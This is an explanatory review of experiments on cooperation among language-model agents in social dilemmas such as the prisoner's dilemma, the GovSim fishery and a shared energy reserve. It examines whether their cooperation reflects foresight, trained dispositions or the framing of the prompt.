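# How far cooperation among language-model agents depends on framing, prompts and the choice of model

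## The games, the agents and what researchers vary

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, set up to choose actions as well as write text. Companies have begun to let these agents shop and negotiate for people, and the interests of two agents that meet this way may only partly agree. Since 2023 researchers have studied such encounters by having agents play social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The results are hard to reconcile. In the same game, cooperation can hold steady or collapse depending on the model, the story in the prompt, and sometimes the prompt's layout alone.

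### How a language model plays a game

In these experiments, a model's only information about the current game comes from its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, set a pattern that much later work follows. They described the payoffs in sentences, added a record of the earlier rounds, and ended with a question asking for a choice. Two models received the same game, and each answered with a single letter. The researchers then added both answers and scores to the record, sent the longer prompt to each model, and repeated this for ten rounds. The model itself doesn't change between rounds, so any retaliation or forgiveness is a response to the text of the current prompt.

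Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used the same three parts (rules, history, question) with 25 models. In round 7 of 10, a model might read that both players chose J for four rounds, then the other player chose F twice, and that it must now choose J or F. J means cooperate and F means defect, but the prompt uses neither word. Affonso drew the pair of letters at random for each game and shuffled the order of the options, because a model may favour one letter or whichever option comes first.

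The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent takes the cooperative action. But an agent that reciprocates will score high with a cooperator and low with a defector, so the rate depends on the partner as much as on the agent. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this problem by asking each model for its opening move and for its reply to each of the four possible results of the previous round, fifty times per question. Together, the answers define a strategy, and one can then calculate how that strategy would play against any opponent. However, the model sees only one round of history (two in a further experiment), whereas in a real game it would see every earlier round.

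### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest social dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Many of the experiments use the points below, with player A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A therefore scores more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the same argument holds for any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (here 5), R the reward for mutual cooperation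 (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0).

In a repeated game, players can respond to each other's earlier moves, so defecting in one round can lower a player's score in later ones. For example, a partner using a strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other side first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds against this partner, a player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while a player who always cooperates gets 30.

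When nobody knows which round will be the last, what counts is the chance *p* that another round follows. Cooperating throughout with a grim-trigger partner earns, on average,

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3 / (1 − *p*),

while defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is one half or more. For other payoffs the condition is

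*p* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

So cooperation can benefit even a purely selfish player if further rounds are likely enough and the partner responds to the player's moves. But against a partner who always defects, defecting is still the best reply.

This changes when the players know which round is last. Against the grim-trigger partner, the best a player can do over ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, for 32 points, because there is no eleventh round in which the partner can retaliate. If both players reason this way, each expects the other to defect in round ten whatever happens. Cooperating in round nine therefore can't secure cooperation in round ten, so both defect in round nine too. The same argument, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both players defect from the start.

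The argument for defecting is stronger for the final round than for the first. In the final round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The argument for defecting in the first round requires each player to be certain that the other is rational and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, to stay certain even after a long run of cooperation that, by the same argument, should never occur. People seldom play that way, and neither did the models that Pal and colleagues tested. Told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, four of the five models cooperated in every round of every game, and the fifth, GPT-5, defected only in the last round.

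Affonso announced the number of rounds, while Pal and colleagues mentioned only "several rounds" in their main experiments. The two studies' cooperation rates are therefore not directly comparable, even with identical payoffs.

### Larger groups and shared stocks

In a public goods game, several players each decide how much to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gave four players 20 points each and multiplied the pot by 1.6, so every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each player. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 points. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. A player loses 0.6 points for each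 point contributed, while the group gains 0.6, so the game poses the same conflict as the prisoner's dilemma, but with more players and more than two choices.

A common-pool resource is a shared stock that regrows if its users leave enough of it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version for language models, the fishery in the GovSim simulation. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it never recovers. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 double back to 100. If each catches 12 tons, the remaining 40 grow only to 80. A second month at that rate leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month.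 By then each has caught 32 tons, whereas catching 10 tons a month would have given each agent 120 over the simulated year.

A player who pays nothing into the pot does well for itself in that round, but an agent that overfishes the lake may be greedy or may not have realized that 12 is too many. An observer cannot tell which from the catch alone.

### Changing the game and changing its description

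Six things vary across these experiments.

| What researchers vary | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Affonso ran models from seven developers on the same games | The player |
| Opponent | A copy of the same model (self-play), a different model, or a fixed rule such as copying the other's last move | The other player |
| Rules | Pal and colleagues raised the chance of the game ending after each round from 1% to 50% | The game |
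| Frame | Bin Tareaf relabelled the two actions as acting fairly and exploiting | The story, with payoffs fixed |
| Persona instruction | Bin Tareaf gave agents a self-interested or a prosocial character | What the agent is supposed to be or want |
| Form of the prompt | Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order | The layout |

Changing the numbers in a payoff table can change the game itself or only how it is described. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff by the same constant, from 0.01 up to 1,000. Multiplying 5, 3, 1 and 0 by ten, for example, gives 50, 30, 10 and 0, and the condition for cooperation becomes *p* ≥ (50 − 30) / (50 − 10), which is still one half. Every preference and best reply also stays the same, so standard theory predicts no effect. Pal and colleagues instead set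 mutual cooperation at 10 points, lone cooperation at 0, lone defection at 10 + *x* and mutual defection at *x*, which makes the condition *p* ≥ *x*/10. Raising *x* from 1 to 9 keeps the game a prisoner's dilemma but makes cooperation far harder to sustain, so a sensible player should take the change into account.

(The zero in the scaling experiment has a condition attached, which Han and colleagues state themselves: the numbers in the prompt must be all that the agent cares about. Someone who would shrug off a loss of five dollars may think harder about five thousand.)

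Frames and persona instructions are harder to classify. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates design-level changes, which alter the substance of a simulation, from representation-level changes, which present the same substance differently, for instance by turning a character description from a paragraph into bullet points. Bin Tareaf draws nearly the same line and counts frames as design-level changes, because a word like "exploiting" adds a judgement that the payoff table lacks. That seems right, since a new layout gives a model no reason to play differently, whereas a moral label gives it some reason. A persona instruction comes close to an order. If a model defects after reading that it is selfish, it is following that instruction, so its choice is weak evidence of how it would play otherwise.

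### Disposition or surface cue

A central question in all of this work is whether an agent's cooperation comes from a disposition or from surface cues. A disposition is a tendency that belongs to the model and shows across wordings, games and opponents. Surface cues are features of the prompt that change behaviour without changing the game or the agent's task. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, so its earlier cooperation is hard to attribute to a disposition. Three tests help to distinguish the two.

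An invariance test checks whether play stays the same under irrelevant changes, such as a different order of options, unit or layout. A model that always defects or ignores the prompt passes perfectly, so passing is not enough by itself. In tests by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave identical answers whether the game had a 1% or a 50% chance of stopping after each round, a difference that should have mattered. Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, therefore ask that play stay steady when only the form changes and shift in the expected direction when the substance changes.

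Researchers disagree somewhat about which changes to a game count as substantive. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines robustness as unchanged play whenever the payoffs are unchanged, so any response to a story is a failure. Greiche and colleagues had an agent decide whether its hospital should give emergency supplies to another hospital. They held the payoffs fixed but expected more generosity when a shared regional arrangement covered both hospitals. Their standard is more reasonable for agents that will meet situations described in words and seldom a bare table of points. However, applying it to any frame requires an opinion about what ought to matter. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from changes that plainly shouldn't matter, such as the order of two options.

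A less strict test is whether models keep the same ranking when the wording changes. Suppose one model's cooperation rate drops from 80% to 50% under a new wording, and another's drops from 40% to 10%. Neither rate is invariant, but the first model is still more cooperative, and that difference is plausibly a property of the models. If the order reverses, the case for dispositions is much weaker. Han and colleagues found that a change of payoff scale often pushed different models in opposite directions, which can reverse their ranking. Affonso's ranking, the largest available, is based on neutrally worded games. Affonso had planned to add cover stories and personality prompts but did not run them at scale.

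The hardest test is whether a tendency carries over to new settings. One that appears in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the lake game is specific to a well-known puzzle that appears many times in models' training text. Bin Tareaf tried to detect recitation by changing the payoffs of the repeated dilemma so that cooperating gave a higher payoff whatever the other player did. An agent following the payoffs should then cooperate, while one replaying the familiar experiment may not.

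Researchers have interpreted the results in three partly compatible ways. Piatti and colleagues argue that most agents exhaust a shared resource because they fail to work out how their own catches will affect the group over time. Affonso argues that each model has a strategic personality, which is formed by its developer's training and can change between versions. Ye and colleagues argue that a cooperation rate may reflect the wording and format of the prompt more than any lasting trait of the agent.

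## The view that cooperation fails for want of foresight

Piatti and colleagues drew a fairly hopeful conclusion from GovSim. If most agents ruin the shared resource only because they fail to think through the effects of their catches, it is enough to make models think further ahead, which developers are trying to do anyway, without also making them less greedy. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of groups in which one agent may seize whatever is left in the pool, still attributes most GovSim failures to an inability to reason about the long term.

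### Why a selfish agent should spare the lake

The best argument for this view is that, under the rules of the fishery, overfishing usually leaves even a purely selfish agent worse off, unlike defection in a single prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose four agents catch 10 tons each every month, and the fifth catches 20 just once. The lake drops from 100 tons to 40, which double to 80. The group can then take 40 tons a month without shrinking the stock, but the other four already take that much. The fifth agent has gained 10 tons, but it must catch nothing from then on to keep the lake at 80. If it goes back to catching 10, the stock falls to 60, then to 20, and the next harvest empties the lake.

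Taking everything at once works no better. If the others take 10 tons each, the fifth agent can take at most 60 tons, which it would also catch in six months at 10 tons a month. If it waited a month, it could take 10 tons first and the 60 afterwards. Taking the 60 tons earns more than restraint only in the last month, and the prompt doesn't specify when that is. The prompt sets earnings at $1,000 per ton and gives each fisherman the goal of optimizing his income "in the long run over many months". An agent that pursued this goal selfishly but competently would catch about 10 tons a month, as long as it expected the others to do the same. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, it therefore looks more like a mistake than greed.

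But if the other four agents ask for 25 tons each, they empty the lake by themselves. Holding back then saves no fish, and the fifth agent does best to ask for as much as it can. So an agent could foresee all of this correctly and still ask for the maximum because it doesn't trust the others, and such mistrust is harder to rule out than greed.

### The first harvest

Each GovSim group consists of five copies of one model, named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. At the start of a month, each agent reads the rules, a few dated notes from its own memory, and a question about how many tons it will catch, from 0 to 100. The rules include a worked example in which the group catches 30 of 90 tons and the remaining 60 grow back to 100. The prompt also includes an instruction to think step by step. If the five requests add up to more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, ton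 by ton, until none are left. A "mayor" then announces every catch, the agents talk, and each one writes notes for its later planning.

The order matters because the agents make their first catch before anyone has spoken. If each takes 20 tons, an equal fifth of the lake, no fish are left to double in number or to negotiate over.

Piatti and colleagues measured how many months the stock lasted, the share of runs that reached month twelve (the survival rate), each agent's average total catch, how evenly the agents shared the catch, and the share of individual catches above the sustainable limit. The limit for the whole group is half the current stock. They ran each model fifteen times, five in the fishery and five in each of two retellings of the same problem.

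Eleven of the sixteen models in the paper's tables never reached month twelve. The best was GPT-4o, with a survival rate of 53.3%, followed by Claude-3 Opus at 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo at 40%, Qwen-110B at 20% and GPT-4 at 6.7%. These models all date from 2023 or 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them.

For seven of the eleven failing models, the average total catch was exactly 20 tons per agent in every scenario. With five agents, that is the entire stock of 100 tons, so these groups took everything in the first harvest. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery and found that the same models passed and failed. It also links the early collapses to the agents not having talked before the first harvest.

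One of the seven, Llama-2-70B, provides some of the best evidence for the foresight view. In all five fishery runs, every agent ended up with exactly 20 tons, which random allocation would be very unlikely to produce. The agents had apparently divided the fish equally, which is fair in a sense and is what one would expect if they had overlooked the need to leave fish to breed. In the Llama-3-8B groups, some agents took far more than others, which looks more selfish, though bad arithmetic could also produce that result.

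The survival rates are imprecise because each model had only fifteen runs. GPT-4o's 53.3% is eight runs out of fifteen. If the runs were independent, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. Claude-3 Opus, in second place, survived seven runs, just one fewer. Even a model that never survived could have a true rate of up to about 20%. The runs were probably not independent, because the researchers set each model to give its most likely answer every time, which makes repeated runs of one scenario more alike than independent trials would be.

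### The same arithmetic in a pasture and a river

The two retellings change the fishery's story but keep its numbers, so an agent that understood the fishery would have nothing new to work out. In the pasture, five shepherds decide how many flocks to bring to 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare. In the pollution scenario, five factory owners on a river decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of the water. The remaining grass or clean water doubles every month, just as the fish do.

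The models' results changed a great deal. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, that lasted the full year.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |
| The other eleven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

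GPT-4-turbo survived in all five fishing runs and in none of the five sheep runs. If the story made no difference, five survivals and five collapses would split this cleanly between the two stories only about once in 126 times. This is the most extreme contrast in the table, so that figure somewhat overstates the evidence. Claude-3 Opus's results also varied with the story. It kept the pasture alive in four runs out of five but used up the whole river in the first month of all five pollution runs. Which model did better also depended on the story, with GPT-4-turbo ahead on fish and Opus well ahead on sheep.

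Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has a single variable, whereas the other scenarios have two, such as sheep and grass. If so, the results would still fit the foresight view, since a harder problem leaves more room for error. Their tests of the models' reasoning only partly support this explanation. In separate questions about each scenario, GPT-4o calculated the sustainable limit correctly 97% of the time for the fishery, 86% for the pasture and 76% for the river, so the arithmetic seems to get harder for that model. But GPT-4o survived more often at the river than in the pasture. Claude-3 Opus found the limit at least 98% of the time in all three scenarios, yet its survival rate ranged from four runs in five to none, depending on the scenario.

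GPT-4o's average survival rate of 53.3% combines a perfect record in one scenario with poor records in two others, so it does not describe how the model did in any of them.

### What the models could work out when asked

To find out which abilities matter, Piatti and colleagues gave every model four kinds of short question, with 150 versions of each. Every question started from a stock of 10 to 100 units.

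- One asked for a forecast: if each fisherman catches *M* tons, how many will there be next month? With a stock of *N*, the correct answer is 2(*N* − 5*M*), up to the maximum of 100.
- Another repeated the question from the game, asking how much the agent would catch, and counted any sustainable amount as correct.
- A third asked for the largest catch per person that would keep the stock from shrinking, on the assumption that everyone catches the same.
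- The fourth asked for the same limit but left out that assumption.

The researchers then compared each model's scores with its average survival time in the game. They measured the relationship with R², the share of the variation in survival time that a straight line fitted to the scores accounts for. R² was high for all four tests, at 0.69 for forecasting, 0.92 for choosing a sustainable catch, 0.76 for the limit with the assumption and 0.82 for the limit without it.

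The highest R², 0.92, is the least informative, because the question about choosing a catch has the same wording as the game's own harvest prompt. A model that takes too much in the test is therefore very likely to take too much in the first month. The result shows that models behave consistently between the test and the game, but it doesn't explain why they choose the amounts they do.

The other three correlations have a more ordinary weakness. Eleven of the sixteen models lasted less than two months on average, so the fitted line mostly reflects the gap between those eleven and the five that did better. Those five include the largest and most expensive models of their time, which would probably score higher on almost any test. A correlation across models can't show whether their lakes survived because of foresight, better reading of instructions, or caution learned in training.

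Piatti and colleagues describe the fourth question as a test of forming beliefs about other agents, which seems generous. The question is still how much "each fisherman" can catch, and the correct answer is the same number as before. A model can get full marks without predicting what the others will do, but whether restraint makes sense in the first harvest depends on that prediction.

Individual models are more revealing than the correlations. Llama-3-70B calculated the limit correctly in 97% of the pasture questions and forecast the grass correctly in 76%. In the game, its shepherds used up the entire pasture in the first month of every run. When the researchers asked it how many flocks it would bring, it never once gave a sustainable number. GPT-3.5 forecast the grass correctly 91% of the time and also lost the whole pasture in the first month, five times out of five. (Claude-3 Opus at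 the river is a less clean case. It found the limit at least 99% of the time but got next month's pollution right only 11% of the time.)

These cases rule out the simplest form of the foresight view, in which agents overuse a resource because they can't do the calculation. They leave open a weaker form, in which the models can do the calculation when asked, but don't do it when asked only how much to take.

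### Giving agents the missing thought

If agents overlook the consequences of everyone acting alike, a reminder should help. Piatti and colleagues based their reminder on universalization, an idea from moral philosophy and psychology that means judging an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. People reason this way in social dilemmas. If an agent that plans to take as many fish as it can did the same, it would notice that five such agents leave no fish.

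The experiment added a one-sentence warning to each agent's memory. For a full lake, the warning was that the fish population would shrink next month if everyone caught more than 10 tons. Average survival time rose by four months and average total catch by 29 tons per agent, excluding the two cases that already had the maximum. GPT-4o survived all fifteen of its runs, up from eight without the warning.

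The sentence prompts the agent to consider what happens if everyone does the same, but it also contains the sustainable limit, so the agent no longer has to calculate anything.

GPT-4o's results in the fishery suggest that the sentence worked largely by giving agents a number. Without the sentence, its groups already survived every run, and almost none of their catches exceeded the limit. They fished less than they could have, about 71 tons per agent over the year out of a possible 120. With the sentence, the average rose to 117 tons. Knowing the precise limit would lead careful fishermen to catch more, but a moral reminder to consider the group would hardly do so.

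Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested this directly with newer and smaller models. They confirmed that the sentence improves results but attributed most of the gain to the numerical instruction and little to the principle. When they tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, varied how abstractly the prompt expressed the principle. Older models gained a good deal from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the prompt only implied it.

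This weakens the claim about moral reasoning more than the claim about foresight. An agent aiming to empty the lake regardless would have little reason to change its catch after learning that the stock will shrink. Most agents changed theirs, so perhaps they had only lacked the information.

But a lack of foresight probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because some models could already calculate the limit. The table shows two models' accuracy on the limit question, in the version that assumes equal catches, and how many of its five runs each model survived.

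| Model and scenario | Limit correct when asked | Survived without the sentence | Survived with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, fishery | 100% | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-3-70B, pasture | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B, pollution | 97% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude-3 Haiku, fishery | 9% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude-3 Haiku, pasture | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Claude-3 Haiku, pollution | 26% | 0 | 0 |

Claude-3 Haiku fits the simple account fairly well in the fishery. It could seldom work out the limit by itself, but its groups survived every time the prompt stated it. Llama-3-70B could work out the limit without the added sentence, yet in two of the scenarios five runs collapsed without it and five survived with it. Presumably the sentence led the model to take the limit into account when choosing how much to use. In the pasture, however, Llama-3-70B could calculate the limit and had it in the prompt, but still used up all the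 grass in the first month of every run. A lack of foresight doesn't obviously explain this result.

The agents that succeeded may also have simply repeated a number that appeared near the question, much as people's estimates drift towards a figure they have just seen. A prompt with a false limit, say 14 tons, would help to distinguish copying from reasoning. An agent that copies would catch 14 tons, whereas one that reasons about the lake should notice that five such catches leave only 30 tons, which grow to 60.

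### Conversation and a greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also removed the conversations for the four models with survival rates above 10%. The share of catches above the sustainable limit rose by about 22 percentage points. They conclude that communication is key to sustainable use.

The effect on survival is much less clear. Groups lasted about one month less on average without conversation, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.109). In the fishery, none of the four models' groups collapsed sooner. GPT-4o's groups survived the full year there without talking, even though almost a third of their catches exceeded the limit, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when they could talk. At the river, GPT-4o's average survival dropped from 9.2 months with conversation to 2.4 without it, while Claude-3 Opus's rose from one month to 3.8.

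Where talk helped, it may have done so by spreading foresight. In one conversation, John adds up the month's catches, notes that 49 tons have left 51 in the lake, and warns that this is cutting it close. Kate proposes a joint limit of 40. After that exchange, only one agent in five needs to have done the calculation. But the exchange also gives the agents a reason to expect restraint from each other, so it addresses mistrust as well. The researchers used GPT-4-turbo to sort the agents' messages by type, and its labels matched a human's 72% of the time in a sample. It classed 54% of the messages as negotiation, such as persuading or seeking agreement, and 45% as information. Because the conversations contained so much of both, removing all conversation can't show which one the agents needed.

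Talk also couldn't help the groups that emptied the lake in the first month, because they had nothing left to discuss. The experiment excluded the models those groups used.

A further experiment tested whether a sustainable group could cope with a selfish outsider. Four copies of GPT-4o played for three months, and then a fifth agent joined without having seen the earlier months. Its prompt described a businessman who wants to make money, doesn't care whether the lake has fish in future, and is willing to break rules. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, the average survival time from 9.3 months to 6.6, and the average catch from 66 tons to about 35.

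The drop in the survival rate is three runs, from eight survivals to five. A gap that size would appear by chance nearly half the time even if the newcomer had no effect. The fishery groups still survived every run, and all three lost runs came from the pasture and the river, where GPT-4o was already unreliable. The researchers also gave the original four agents a new prompt describing them as locals who care about their village, so the comparison involves two new personas.

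This experiment provides little evidence about foresight, because the newcomer was instructed to ignore the future. It does show how easily other agents could talk the newcomer out of that. In one conversation, the newcomer, Luke, has just caught 40 of a total of 80 tons. He had been explicitly instructed to take risks and break rules, but after a single round of polite complaint he answers that he is "open to discussing a more balanced strategy". Being so easily persuaded can help protect the fish stock, but it also suggests that whatever an agent has read most recently can outweigh its goals.

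### Impatience in a shared power reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) tests the foresight view in a way that GovSim couldn't. It calculates what selfish but patient users would do with a shared resource and compares this with what the agents did.

Four agents each run a household that generates surplus electricity by day and runs short at night. Each can store energy privately, add some to a shared reserve, draw from the reserve, or cut its own use. The reserve replenishes itself fastest at an intermediate level, and deep discharge wears it out. All four agents are copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each agent's goal is to keep its own power on. They can't talk to each other or see what the others have drawn.

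The researchers kept demand fixed and varied how fast the reserve regrew. All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could regrow what the households needed, but ran it down when need exceeded the highest possible regrowth by 10% or 20%. At 20%, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, and the same agents then received poorer service.

The agents could have avoided depleting the reserve by cutting back. In the researchers' calculations, a planner acting for the whole group preserves the reserve, and so do four selfish households if they value service in the next round at 95% of service now. The households deplete it much as the agents did only when they care far less about the future, which is why Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the groups behaved like "impatient optimisers". This is stronger evidence against greed as the cause than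 anything in GovSim, because selfish households with enough patience would have kept the reserve going.

The agents may not have weighed the future at all. At the higher level of scarcity, need was 1.2 times the maximum regrowth, and the groups' requests in the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times that maximum. The three models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the requests were roughly what we would expect if each agent asked every night for whatever it was short of. This habit would preserve a plentiful reserve without any planning and drain a scarce one, as happened here.

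Mistrust is another possible explanation. The agents never saw how total need compared with regrowth, and they had no way to check whether anyone else was saving energy. A household that plans ahead might reasonably decide that its restraint would only leave more for the others to draw. Giving the agents both pieces of information while leaving their goal unchanged would help show whether they lacked foresight or a reason to act on it.

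## The view that each model carries a cooperative disposition from its training

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and found that their skill varied fairly little, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation therefore seems to need more than foresight. Affonso's explanation is that models learn strategy from training text that all developers share, but get their willingness to cooperate from the later training that each developer designs.

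### Similar skill, different cooperation

Ten of the 38 games test cooperation. They include four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three public goods games and a common-pool resource game. The others test different abilities. In most of the coordination games, for example, the players do well only if they make the same choice. In a "beauty contest", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins, so it helps to think about what the others are thinking.

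Affonso measured the spread of scores with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for depth of strategic reasoning. For cooperation, it is about 0.5 when calculated from the published rates.

Part of this contrast comes from how the measures work. Two players who choose at random between two options match half the time, so coordination scores have little room to fall. Scores for strategic reasoning did vary, from 0.54 to 0.90, but differences in skill of that size seem unlikely to produce a 70-point gap in cooperation.

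GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% cooperation rate may reflect game-theoretic reasoning more than a disposition to defect. Affonso's prompts include the number of rounds, and the textbook strategy for a game of known length is to defect from the start. GPT-5 Nano also uses "optimal" and "equilibrium" in its written reasoning two to three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6 does. Testing it in games with no announced ending would help show whether it defects out of habit or because of the textbook argument.

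The ranking also depends on whom each model played. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripted partners, such as one that always cooperates. The other sixteen, mostly cheaper models, also played each other. As a result, Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 only 50% of the time. Both models usually repay cooperation, so this matters a good deal. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of moves and answered each at its usual rate, it would have cooperated in about 51% of those rounds instead of 37%, which closes almost half the gap between the two. (This correction is probably too large, because a model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation back.)

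### The last round

Comparing how models respond to the same situation is fairer. The final round is the most revealing situation because nobody can retaliate afterwards. A model that has cooperated only to keep its partner cooperating should stop in that round.

The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for six of Affonso's models. The last two columns cover all rounds after the first.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
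|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated at similar rates. According to Affonso, people in such experiments typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% for nine rounds, but it then defected in every final round. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. Other models fall between these patterns, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose cooperation rate dropped by about half at the end.

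Affonso infers that Gemini 3 Pro builds trust in order to exploit it, and that the Claude models treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself. The evidence about Gemini is good, at least on timing, because little except the approaching end distinguishes round ten from round nine. The evidence about Claude is weaker. Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round ten as in round nine, which would be expected if it valued cooperation, but also if it followed the same rule every round regardless of the ending. Affonso concedes that the experiment can't separate these explanations. It would help to ask the model, just before its last move, which choice would earn more.

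### Reciprocation and forgiveness

The last two columns of the table show how often a model cooperates after its partner has cooperated, which Affonso calls reciprocation, and after its partner has defected, which Affonso calls forgiveness. A model with 100% reciprocation and 0% forgiveness would copy its partner's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat.

Affonso sorts the models into types by these two rates. "Strict reciprocators", such as Claude Opus 4.6, reciprocate more than 60% of the time and forgive less than 10%. "Grudge-holders", such as Gemini 3 Pro, reciprocate as much but forgive less than 3%. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Nano, rarely cooperate whatever their partner does. Several models reciprocate more weakly, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%).

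The data don't support the distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders. Gemini 3 Pro forgave 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.5 forgave 7 of 172, yet they are classified as different types. GPT-4.1 forgave only 1.5%, which should make it a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. More fundamentally, the forgiveness rate doesn't measure how the two types differ. Affonso likens strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and grudge-holders to grim trigger, but both strategies defect immediately after a defection and differ only once the partner returns to cooperating.

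The two rates show that some models respond to their partner's last move and others barely do. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate changed by 88 points depending on that move, while GPT-5 Nano's changed by one point.

Pal and colleagues get a clearer view by eliciting whole strategies. After mutual cooperation, all five of their models cooperated. After mutual defection, Claude Sonnet 4 always offered to cooperate again and GPT-4o never did. Claude Sonnet 4 also returned to cooperation after exploiting its partner, whereas GPT-4o kept defecting. Models that look identical during mutual cooperation can therefore behave quite differently after a defection.

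### Habits that ignore the stakes

A disposition should persist when circumstances change, and some of these habits are almost too persistent. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only if its partner had just exploited it, and it kept to that rule even when Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs to make cooperation much harder to sustain.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found a similar rigidity in five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and may pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*. If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, or 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does best by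 meeting the target when *p* is above one half and by paying nothing when it is below.

Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, and lost every unit they gave. In separate questions, Huynh and colleagues asked which of the two plans would earn more on average. Several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their payments hardly changed. Like Llama-3-70B when it overgrazed the pasture, these models could do the calculation but didn't act on it, though here they gave too much.

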